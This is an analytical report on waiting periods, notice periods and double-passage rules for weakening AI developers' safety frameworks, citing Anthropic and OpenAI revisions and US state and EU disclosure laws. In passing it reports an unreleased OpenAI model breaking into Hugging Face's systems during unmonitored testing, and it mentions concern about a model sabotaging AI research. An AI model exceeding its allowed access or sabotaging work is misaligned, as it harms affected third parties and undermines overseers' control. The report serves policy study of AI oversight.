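# Delay, double-passage and cooling-off rules for loosening AI safety commitments

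## What is a delay rule, and why propose one for AI safety commitments?

A delay rule requires a waiting period between a decision to change something and the day the change takes effect. Such rules are old and common. *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment* (Albert, 2019) points out that many democratic constitutions prescribe when politicians may take each step towards amending them, and merger law in many countries makes companies wait for a competition authority before they close a deal. AI developers, by contrast, can usually weaken their published safety promises on the day they announce the change, which a delay rule would prevent.

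Developers make these promises in safety frameworks, published documents that set out which AI capabilities they treat as dangerous and what safeguards they will apply when a model has them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Most frameworks pair a capability threshold with a safeguard. One threshold in the Anthropic framework that METR reviewed was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's safeguards for models that can help with such weapons include classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, limits on access, and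 security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

All twelve frameworks also provide for their own revision, which is reasonable because a developer that finds a safeguard useless ought to drop it. But the developer both writes the promise and is bound by it. If it can lower a safeguard on Monday and release a model under the new text on Tuesday, someone who read the old text on Sunday knows what the developer intended that day but little about which safeguards will apply to the release.

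Even without formal hurdles, concern for reputation can discourage rule changes. New Zealand can change its constitution by ordinary legislation, but the political theorist Jon Elster, in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), cites a legal scholar's remark that moral and political restraints remain even there. It is less clear how far such restraints hold for a company. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped language implying that it would pause development or deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments as a result. It also points out that the old promise had always been conditional, because a footnote contained a parity exception, this report's term for a clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards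 because a competitor has gone ahead without comparable ones.

Williams and Freund nonetheless favoured the revision on balance, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will follow. That is a real objection to making promises hard to change, but it has less force against making them slow to change, since a developer under a delay rule can still drop a promise it no longer means to keep.

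### The argument over last-minute changes

Anthropic narrowed a security requirement about a week before announcing that the required protections were in place. *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the protections in May 2025 but objected to lowering the bar quietly and at the last minute. A late change can also hide a breach, because a developer that never met the old standard can lower it and then announce that it meets the standard. Greenblatt allowed that Anthropic may have complied throughout, but outsiders had no way to check.

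Owen Cotton-Barratt replied three days later, arguing the opposing case although he was unsure whether he disagreed. He wrote that safety policies should not work this way if developers understood the risks well in advance. But often they don't, and their understanding improves as the decision approaches, so even a developer with perfectly unbiased judgement will sometimes conclude late that a lower bar is enough. He conceded that biased judgement produces the same pattern and that outsiders struggle to tell the two apart. He saw this as a reason to prefer something other than voluntary policies, but not to treat voluntary policies as if they were already binding, which he thought might even slow the move to a better regime. He valued them mainly for showing how a company is thinking at a given moment.

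Greenblatt replied with an argument about time rather than honesty. On this view, much of the point of publishing a policy is to let people comment on it in advance and press for something better. With a last-minute change, "the world may not have time to understand the change and respond". Greenblatt wanted a presumption against substantially weakening a policy as the developer applies it, and a stronger presumption if the developer gives no good explanation, but not an absolute ban. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic. He suggested that companies state in their policies how they will update them, perhaps with a period for public comment before a change takes effect, and thought even a short period could help.

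Cotton-Barratt's honest late change and the self-serving one look alike on the day they are announced. A comment period requires the developer to publish its reasons and keep the old safeguard in place while others read them, so nobody has to guess the motive. This also delays an honest developer, which may be expensive if a finished model is waiting to be released.

### Four kinds of delay

A *loosening* is a change that lowers a safeguard, raises the threshold that triggers it, or removes a promise. The *effective date* is the day the changed text begins to govern the developer's decisions.

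A *notice period* is the time between publication of the changed text and its effective date. A *cooling-off period* is a compulsory gap between making a decision and acting on it, whether or not outsiders know about it. A *waiting period* is time in which an authority can investigate the change and block it. *Double passage* requires the same text to be approved twice, with time or an election between the votes. If that election can change who casts the second vote, it is called an *intervening election*.

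In an invented example, a developer's framework requires two employees to approve any copying of a dangerous model's weights, and the board wants to require only one. The board votes on the change on day 0. A model covered by the safeguard is due for release on day 20. It is a *pending launch*, meaning a model already in training, testing or release preparation when someone proposes the loosening. The lengths of time below are arbitrary.

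| Rule | Day 0 | During the wait | When one approval is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Board votes and publishes | There is no wait | Day 0 |
| Notice period, 60 days | Board votes and publishes | Outsiders read and object but cannot veto | Day 60 |
| Cooling-off period, 60 days | Board votes, in private if it likes | Directors can change their minds; outsiders may know nothing | Day 60 |
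| Waiting period, 60 days | Developer files the change with an authority | The authority investigates | Day 60, unless the authority blocks it |
| Double passage, 180 days | Board votes for the first time | Shareholders elect new directors on day 150 | Day 180, if the renewed board approves the same text |

Under any of the four delays, a release on day 20 has to meet the old two-person requirement. The developer can comply, postpone the release, or, next time, start the delay 60 days before it needs the change. Sceptics mean this last option when they say that companies would simply wait out a delay.

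A further provision, the *restart* rule, guards against a developer publishing a mild proposal, waiting for critics to lose interest and substituting a harsher one at the end of the notice period. If the board rewrites its proposal on day 40 so that it also ends the logging of access to the weights, the notice period starts again and the new text cannot take effect before day 100.

Some constitutions let an amendment pass with a smaller majority if it takes longer. In Bulgaria, as Elster describes in *Compromisos previos y constitucionalismo*, an amendment passes if three quarters of all members of parliament back it in three votes on three different days. A proposal that gets more than two thirds but less than three quarters can return after two to five months, and then needs only two thirds.

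### What the time is for

A delay can do five quite different things, and the conditions for one may be useless for another.

Greenblatt and Cotton-Barratt wanted to let outsiders read changes and object to them. For that to work, the text has to be published and be clear enough for a stranger to see what has changed, and somebody has to read it. There may be fewer readers than it seems. Greenblatt mentioned that this sort of criticism takes so much time that some specific concerns about AI companies had gone unpublished. The developer must also still be open to persuasion, or the objections will have no effect.

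A delay can also change who decides. In the United States, a law altering the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election to the House of Representatives. The encyclopedia entry *Twenty-seventh Amendment* explains that this gives citizens a chance to vote for or against those who passed the law. Norway requires one parliament to propose a constitutional amendment and another to adopt it, and Sweden and the Netherlands also put an election between two votes. But if the same directors vote on day 0 and day 180, and nobody can replace them in between, the second vote is a formality.

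A board may also loosen a safeguard under temporary pressure, for example because a rival released something last week, or because staff are exhausted and the launch is close. A cooling-off period could help with this even if it is held entirely in private, provided the pressure fades before the period ends.

The fourth use of a delay is to limit what a developer can gain from private information. The developer's staff see test results before anyone else does, and they could time a loosening to suit a model they know will cross a threshold. They gain little from this timing if the delay lasts until the results are public or out of date. The delay works even if no outsider reads the proposed change, but whoever sets its length needs a fair idea of how long such results stay both secret and useful.

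Finally, a delay gives customers time to move to another supplier, employees time to resign, and any authority with the legal power time to stop the change. People who can neither leave nor block the change get only a warning, and they include most of those who would suffer if somebody used a model to build a weapon.

### Delay as self-binding

Elster supplies much of the theory behind the third use. He treats delay as a form of precommitment, in which someone who expects to choose badly later acts now to prevent it. Ulysses made the bad choice impossible by having his crew tie him to the mast. Other devices penalize it, as at a Denver clinic Elster cites, where cocaine addicts could deposit a self-incriminating letter for the clinic to send if a random test found the drug. Delay only slows the choice. Someone who locks up savings can still take them out later for good reasons, but not on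 an impulse. This seems the right kind of restraint for safety frameworks, given Cotton-Barratt's point that some late loosenings are correct.

Bad choices can come from strong feeling and also from the way people discount the future. On the standard economic assumption, a benefit *t* months away keeps a share *r*^*t* of its value, where *r* is a fixed number below one. Elster instead uses hyperbolic discounting, where the share is 1/(1 + *kt*) and *k* is a positive constant. Of the two, only the hyperbolic form lets preferences flip merely because a date approaches.

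Suppose a developer values a release with weakened safeguards in month 6 at 50, and a release with full safeguards in month 8 at 100, and let *k* be 1. At month 0, the early release is worth 50/7, about 7, and the later one 100/9, about 11, so the developer plans to wait. At month 6, the early release is worth 50 and the later one 100/3, about 33, so the developer now prefers the early release. The preference switches exactly one month before the early date, so a rule forcing the developer to commit to the loosening more than a month ahead would preserve the original plan. Elster says that constitution-makers introduced delays to restrain passion and, as far as he knows, never cited this reason, but he thinks delays may have this effect anyway.

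Elster is also clear that delay cannot make a promise credible if it isn't already. If everyone can see that a developer will profit from dropping a safeguard, a 60-day notice period makes its promise to keep the safeguard believable for about 60 days. Elster expects framers to bind themselves against sudden passions but not against lasting passions and interests, and competition between AI developers looks like a lasting interest. Anthropic's main argument in February 2026 was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not. That argument did not come from a passing impulse and would have been just as strong two months later, though a delay would have given critics time to answer it.

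A delay must also be harder to remove than the thing it protects. Poland once had a law requiring a two-thirds majority in parliament to overturn certain decisions of its constitutional court. Parliament could amend that law by simple majority, so Elster calls the requirement essentially fictitious. A notice period has the same defect if a developer writes it into its own framework and can delete it immediately.

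A developer probably would not impose a binding delay on itself. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, observes that emotions tend to have a "short half-life", which makes delay promising, yet people rarely impose delays on themselves to counter passion. The earlier essay quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others; Elster finds this extreme but nearer the truth than the opposite view. Companies have an advantage over nations here because legislatures and courts can hold them to their word, while almost nothing outside a nation can do that.

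Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, focus on incentives rather than impulses. They argue that the timing of a law determines how its benefits and burdens are spread over time, and therefore which groups gain or lose. They defend timing rules as a way to reduce agency problems, the conflicts that arise when some people decide on behalf of others, and to mitigate failures of deliberation. They write about legislatures, but a similar agency problem arises at an AI developer whose managers gain from an early release while outsiders bear much of the risk. The analogy is loose in one respect, because the outsiders do not elect the managers.

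The drawbacks of waiting vary. In a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues, summarised by Fagan and Khan, lawmakers delay a rule more when the legal environment is becoming more certain and the rule's short-term benefits are small. Loosening a commitment when no AI launch depends on it fits that description. When a launch is pending, the short-term benefit is large, so the developer loses most from a delay in the very situation that worried Greenblatt.

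A delay may even make a loosening easier to pass. Fagan, in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, recounts the argument that lawmakers who reject a difficult reform that starts immediately may accept it if it starts later. Similarly, directors who would refuse to drop a safeguard for the model in testing might agree to drop it for next year's. That need not be bad, because distant effective dates can put decision-makers behind a veil of ignorance, as Fagan and Levmore (2017) suggest in *Legislative sunrises*. For example, legislators may agree to create judgeships that start after the next presidential election, before they know who will fill them. A board voting on rules for models it has not yet designed is in a similar position, but not if it times the vote so that the delay ends the day before a release, because it then knows which model the change will affect.

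## How much notice have AI developers given before changing their safety frameworks?

AI developers have usually given no notice before changing their safety frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023. Its public log of them (Anthropic, 2026) lists versions 2.0 to 3.3 by the dates they took effect and gives no earlier publication dates. OpenAI replaced its main framework in April 2025 and announced the new text on the same day the text is dated.

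| In force | Text | Loosened | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Longer gap between tests; one threshold became a prompt for more testing | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Nothing |
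| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No more unilateral promise to keep risk acceptable | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| 2 Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Probably the more lenient reading of an ambiguous threshold | Nothing of substance |
| 29 Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Nothing | More powers for the company's trustees |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Weapons threshold revised, direction unclear | Unclear |
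| 8 Jul 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose redactions |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2 | Persuasion removed; nuclear and radiological risks moved to a research list | Reports on safeguards |

Three of these changes came just before a release. Anthropic brought in version 2.0 a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and version 2.2 eight days before Claude Opus 4. OpenAI published its new framework the day before it released o3 and o4-mini. In each case, the company released a model under the new text before most outsiders could have studied the changes. The dates alone don't prove anything about motive, because both companies release models often.

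Most of the revisions also mix weaker rules with stricter ones, which complicates any delay that applies only to loosenings. Delaying all of version 3.0 by 60 days would also have delayed its risk reports. A developer could instead put the stricter rules into effect at once and the weaker ones later. That seems better, although somebody outside the company would have to check how it classified each change.

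### Who approves a change, and when outsiders hear of it

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to share the text of a new version "prior to or on its effective date" and to record the differences in a changelog. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

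Because of the words "or on", the clause does little more than ban secret amendments. The trustees might object beforehand, but the clause gives them no veto, although since version 3.2 they have had one over the choice of outside reviewers for risk reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people who can propose changes to the policy, and also approves releases and interprets the policy. An officer who finds a requirement awkward to apply can therefore propose changing it.

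In May 2026 OpenAI added a second safety framework, which explains how the company's practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

The amendment clause in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the newer document, allows even less notice than Anthropic's. Several senior staff and internal bodies can propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a phrase that does not clearly require a vote. It then publishes a changelog, with its reasons, within 30 days *of* the update. OpenAI could therefore change the text on 1 June, launch a model on 10 June and explain the change on 1 July. The deadline also covers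 only material updates, and OpenAI's own staff judge which those are. (The next section deals with the legal deadlines that may override this.)

Both companies call their frameworks living documents, and they have good reasons to keep them open to change. Anthropic explained in 2024, for example, that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Such reasons support frequent revision, but they do not explain why a finished text has to take effect the day it is published.

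### Changing a rule after missing it

Greenblatt worries that a developer could lower a standard to hide a breach. When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it relaxed two requirements it had missed, but it also listed the places where it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work. In one area, its tests had not been designed to leave the required safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold scale-up of the model. The new policy dropped the fixed margin because, in Anthropic's view, the science could not support a precise number.

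Anthropic judged that these shortfalls all posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. That may well be right, and a three-day overrun is minor. But outsiders learned of the missed requirements and their looser replacements at the same time, after the replacements had taken effect. Earlier publication would have let them ask whether Anthropic should respond to a missed margin by dropping it or by designing better tests.

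### The insider footnote of May 2025

The change Greenblatt objected to amended a single footnote. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and the third level includes a security standard against theft of a model's weights. The standard had previously excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (roughly, very capable people with inside access working under a government's influence). Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a "minor revision" in its log.

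Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. Two dangers called for the third level: help with making weapons, and AI that automates research. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger becomes serious when many people can use an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards) is more likely to cause this than theft of the weights, which few employees could carry out. With automated research, Anthropic worried more about sabotage by the model itself than about stolen copies.

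Cotton-Barratt defended late changes on the grounds that a developer's understanding improves as the decision approaches. Anthropic's explanation, however, is a general argument about how harm would spread, and does not depend on a new test result. Anthropic could have made it on 31 March, when it revised the thresholds and safeguards in the same policy. Perhaps staff only saw the problem once they tried to meet the standard. Even so, outsiders were well placed to assess the argument. They could have asked, for instance, what would happen if a thief put the weights online, since Anthropic can patch jailbreaks only in copies it controls.

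Anthropic had shown that it could publish its plans early. In October 2024, seven months before it activated the third level, it described the safeguards it was planning, including an insider threat programme and a rule that several people must authorise access to the weights. The descriptions were explicitly non-binding. Version 2.2 removed the requirement that security be good enough to stop a sophisticated insider, though Anthropic could still carry out the plans.

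With a 60-day notice period, the amendment would have taken effect on 13 July 2025. Anthropic would have had to launch Claude Opus 4 under the old footnote or wait up to 52 days. The notice period would not have delayed the launch if Anthropic already met the old standard, and the public would have found out if it did not.

### Version 3.0 and its slow-moving reasons

The February 2026 rewrite was far larger and removed the language about pausing. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to carry out the industry-wide measures on its own.

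In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes, such as pushing its staff to build better classifiers, but gave several reasons why the structure no longer worked. Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had done less than it hoped, so it could not count on them to get other companies to follow. A single company might also be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that meeting the highest of RAND's security standards was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

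Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and chose to restructure openly before it reached those levels. That is a fair defence of the change itself, but it weakens the case for applying it the same day. The problems had built up over two and a half years, and the situation where one developer pauses while less careful rivals set the pace had, by Anthropic's own account, "not yet arisen". None of these reasons required the change to apply on 24 February rather than, say, 60 days later on 25 April.

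One of Anthropic's examples does count against long delays. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to measure biological risk, but such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. A rule change delayed by many months could likewise be out of date by the time it takes effect. This is less worrying when the change loosens a commitment, because the older and usually stricter safeguard stays in place during the delay. The main drawback is that a developer may have to keep a safeguard that no longer does any good.

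The changes in the rewrite were also harder to trace than those in smaller revisions. Anthropic's changelog includes a redline, a copy with the edits marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0. It describes the rewrite in two sentences and refers readers to the announcement. A redline of a completely rewritten document might have been useless, but without one, readers looking for dropped commitments had to compare two long policies by hand when the new one was already in force.

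Version 3.0 also moved much of what Anthropic intends to do out of the policy. Its plans for future safeguards now appear in a separate roadmap, as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering these goals merely because it cannot reach them. It describes its current safeguards in risk reports, published every three to six months. If it departs from a safeguard described there, it generally accounts for this in a later report. It still promises to maintain or improve its existing third-level protections against chemical and biological weapons. But a notice period that covered only the policy would not apply to a lowered goal in the roadmap, or to many changes to the safeguards in the reports.

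### Four revisions in 134 days

The next four versions followed at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. The first of these, version 3.1, is the best evidence in Anthropic's history that a comment period would be useful. Readers told Anthropic that two passages in version 3.0 were unclear, and it rewrote both. So people read these documents closely and Anthropic acts on what they find, but in this case they were correcting a policy that was already in force.

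One unclear passage concerned AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, which could have meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling progress in what AI can do. Anthropic chose the second meaning and explained it with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. The effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that. A developer would therefore probably cross the threshold later under the meaning Anthropic chose.

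It is therefore debatable whether this loosened the policy, and Anthropic's own descriptions differ slightly. On its public log, Anthropic wrote that neither edit significantly changed the substance. In the policy's changelog, it repeated this but added that the threshold edit involved "some substantive changes" to match its underlying intent. If only loosening edits have to wait, a developer has an incentive to call a doubtful edit a clarification, and may sincerely believe it is one.

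Anthropic returned to the same threshold in version 3.4. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but other sources of progress dried up and the overall rate stayed level. Anthropic wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. Someone more worried about how much research AI already does might disagree with the decision. This matters because crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory for any risk report with significant redactions.

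Such frequent changes would complicate a simple notice period. If every version had required 60 days' notice, version 3.1 would have taken effect on 1 June 2026, after Anthropic had already published versions 3.2 and 3.3. Outsiders would have faced one policy in force and three pending. Requiring notice only for changes that loosen commitments would help, since version 3.2 mainly gave the trustees more power and could have taken effect at once. Developers could also hold such loosening changes and publish them together.

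### OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, sixteen months after first publishing it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said OpenAI would track a capability only if its risk was plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be immediate or beyond remedy. Persuasion no longer qualified, and OpenAI said it would deal with that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also added a parity exception, which is discussed in a later section.

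On the day of release, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new structure was more sensible, and he welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, so in his view the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The first version had set a critical threshold for a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to provide part of the answer to AI persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still track it.

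Stein-Perlman's speed suggests that an expert can find the main problems in a new framework within hours. Pressing a company to fix them takes longer, and OpenAI released o3 the next day. Under a 60-day rule, it would still have had to treat persuasion as a tracked risk for that launch.

Google has also made same-day changes. On 4 February 2025 it published new AI principles that dropped its 2018 list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In announcing the change, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, issued a new version of its safety framework the same day.

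Elon Musk's company xAI came closer to consultation by publishing a draft framework in February 2025 and a final one that August. But it had no earlier framework in force between the two, and it released Grok 4 in July. Publishing a draft lets people comment, but it delays a launch only if an earlier commitment still applies.

### The Preparedness Framework rewrite of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a change before making it. On 7 August the company disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting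 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stated that the company "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI tightened its practices without waiting for the rewrite. It had paused some training for two weeks and now required monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A delay rule that applied only to loosening commitments would have let OpenAI take both steps immediately.

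The new text seems to have taken longer. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as critical under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for structured safety arguments as work in progress, but did not make clear whether this was part of the same rewrite. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by 18 November the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

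OpenAI therefore gave the public weeks of warning that the framework would change, but no draft to compare with the old text. The reasons it gave suggest stricter rules, though a rewrite can also drop old promises. In the August announcement, OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations, but it did not promise a delay between publishing the new framework and applying it.

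## What do current laws require when a safety framework changes?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days after making them. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring advance notice, but the notice goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary or nothing.

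California acted first, and the other two states copied most of its wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must write a safety framework, publish it on their websites, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A promise that was once voluntary is therefore legally binding for as long as it stays in the framework.

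Section 22757.12(b)(2) requires a large developer that "makes a material modification" to its framework to publish the modified text and a justification "within 30 days". The 30 days most naturally run from when the change is made, so the section sets a deadline for disclosure but does not require advance notice. Anthropic promises to publish changes on or before the date they take effect, a month ahead of that deadline. OpenAI promises a changelog within 30 days of an update, which is the maximum time the section allows.

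It is less clear when a developer "makes" a change. If a board votes on 1 June for a change that takes effect on 1 August, and the deadline is counted from the vote, the developer must publish by 1 July, a month before the change takes effect. But this gives the public advance notice only if the developer had already chosen to wait before putting the change into effect. The statute also doesn't require the developer to publish the date of the change, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it met the deadline.

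### A launch on day 5

Suppose the developer in the earlier example changes its rule on day 0, so that one employee instead of two must approve any copying of a model's weights. It launches a model on day 5 and publishes the new framework and its reasons on day 30. It has met the deadline, but for 25 days it has sold a model under the weaker rule while its website still showed the stronger one. Would anything else in SB 53 have exposed the change sooner?

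The duty to comply with the framework would help if the old text still bound the developer on day 5. Arguably it did, because the developer must comply with the same document it publishes, and only the old one had been published by then. But allowing 30 days to publish a modified framework makes little sense unless the modification can come before publication. This second argument looks stronger. Even if a court preferred the first, nobody outside the company would know on day 5 that there was anything to take to court.

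The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Because the statute requires only summaries, the developer might write only that it protected the weights in line with its framework. It need not name the version it applied or mention that it had changed the text five days earlier. A more detailed report would mention that one employee can approve a copy of the weights, and a careful reader could notice that this doesn't match the website.

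That sentence would carry some legal risk, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. Anyone who looked up the framework on day 5 would conclude that two people had to approve a copy. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the developer would point to the 30 days the legislature had given it. A cautious lawyer would probably still advise publishing the new text at launch or writing a report too general to mislead anyone. So the ban gives a developer some reason to disclose on day 5 but none to disclose earlier, and writing a vague report is an easier way to comply.

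These launch rules do not apply if the developer keeps the model for its own use. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. For internal use, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months. The public has no right to see the summary.

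The statute protects employees who report the change only if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. A developer that is still within its 30 days has probably not broken the law, so the employee would have to rely on the second ground. The protection covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to journalists.

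### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the governor signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same 30-day provision, launch report and ban on misleading statements as SB 53, so the launch on day 5 would work in the same way.

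New York has a tool that California lacks, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Under the statute, the extra requirements the office may consider include having developers send it their frameworks. Such a rule could at least let an official see changes. The office would have more difficulty requiring publication *before* a change, since a developer could object that the legislature had already allowed 30 days after the change to publish.

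The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also removed a minimum safety standard, which may matter more for loosening. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), written before the amendments, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the New York bill for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring releases that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A standard of that kind limits how far a developer can loosen its framework, whatever notice it gives. SB 53 has no such standard either.

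Illinois enacted its version, SB 315, in 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require a framework until 1 January 2028, so the 30-day rule will apply to little before then.

From 2028 Illinois will also require annual independent audits, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state. A draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law does not include them.

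An Illinois auditor will have access to unredacted frameworks and other material reasonably needed for the audit. That should be enough to establish when a developer actually made a change, which outsiders cannot determine from a website. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit might come many months after the launch on day 5, and the auditor might well conclude that the developer had followed the law.

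### The European deadline

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

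A signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, unredacted access to any update of its framework within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the developer's own procedures require, regardless of when it takes effect. In the example, a change approved on day 0 would have to reach the AI Office by day 7, barring public holidays. That is 23 days before the Californian deadline but two days after the launch.

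Another clause might have prevented that launch. It requires signatories to have confirmed their framework at least two weeks before placing "the model" on the market. The clause appears in the measure on creating a framework, and the separate measure on updating one has no such waiting period. On a narrow reading, the clause applies only when a developer first adopts a framework, so the developer could amend it the day before any later launch. On a broad reading, the framework for each new model must be confirmed two weeks before that model's release. A developer that changed its framework on day 0 could then not launch a model under it until day 14, and by then the AI Office would have had the new text for at least a week.

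The position of the clause favours the narrow reading. But signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours the broad reading. If the broad reading is right, the Code already contains a short notice period for changes that affect a new model.

Even then, the public might never see the notice, because signatories publish a summary of their framework and its updates only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material. The AI Office gets more information than Californians do, because every update must come with a changelog that gives the reasons, version number and date. Signatories also promise to keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could object that a loosened safeguard is inadequate, while a Californian official could object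 only that the developer published the change late.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Before or after effect | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Material modification | 30 days | After, if the change applies at once | Public | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Material modification | 30 days | After, if the change applies at once | Public | $1m, then $3m |
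| Illinois, SB 315 (framework duty from 2028) | Material modification | 30 days | After, if the change applies at once | Public | $1m, then $3m |
| EU Code, updates | Any confirmed update | 5 business days | Either, depending on the effective date | AI Office | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act |
| EU Code, framework before launch | Placing a model on the market | 2 weeks before | Before launch, if the clause covers updates | None named; the AI Office gets the text under the rule above | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act |

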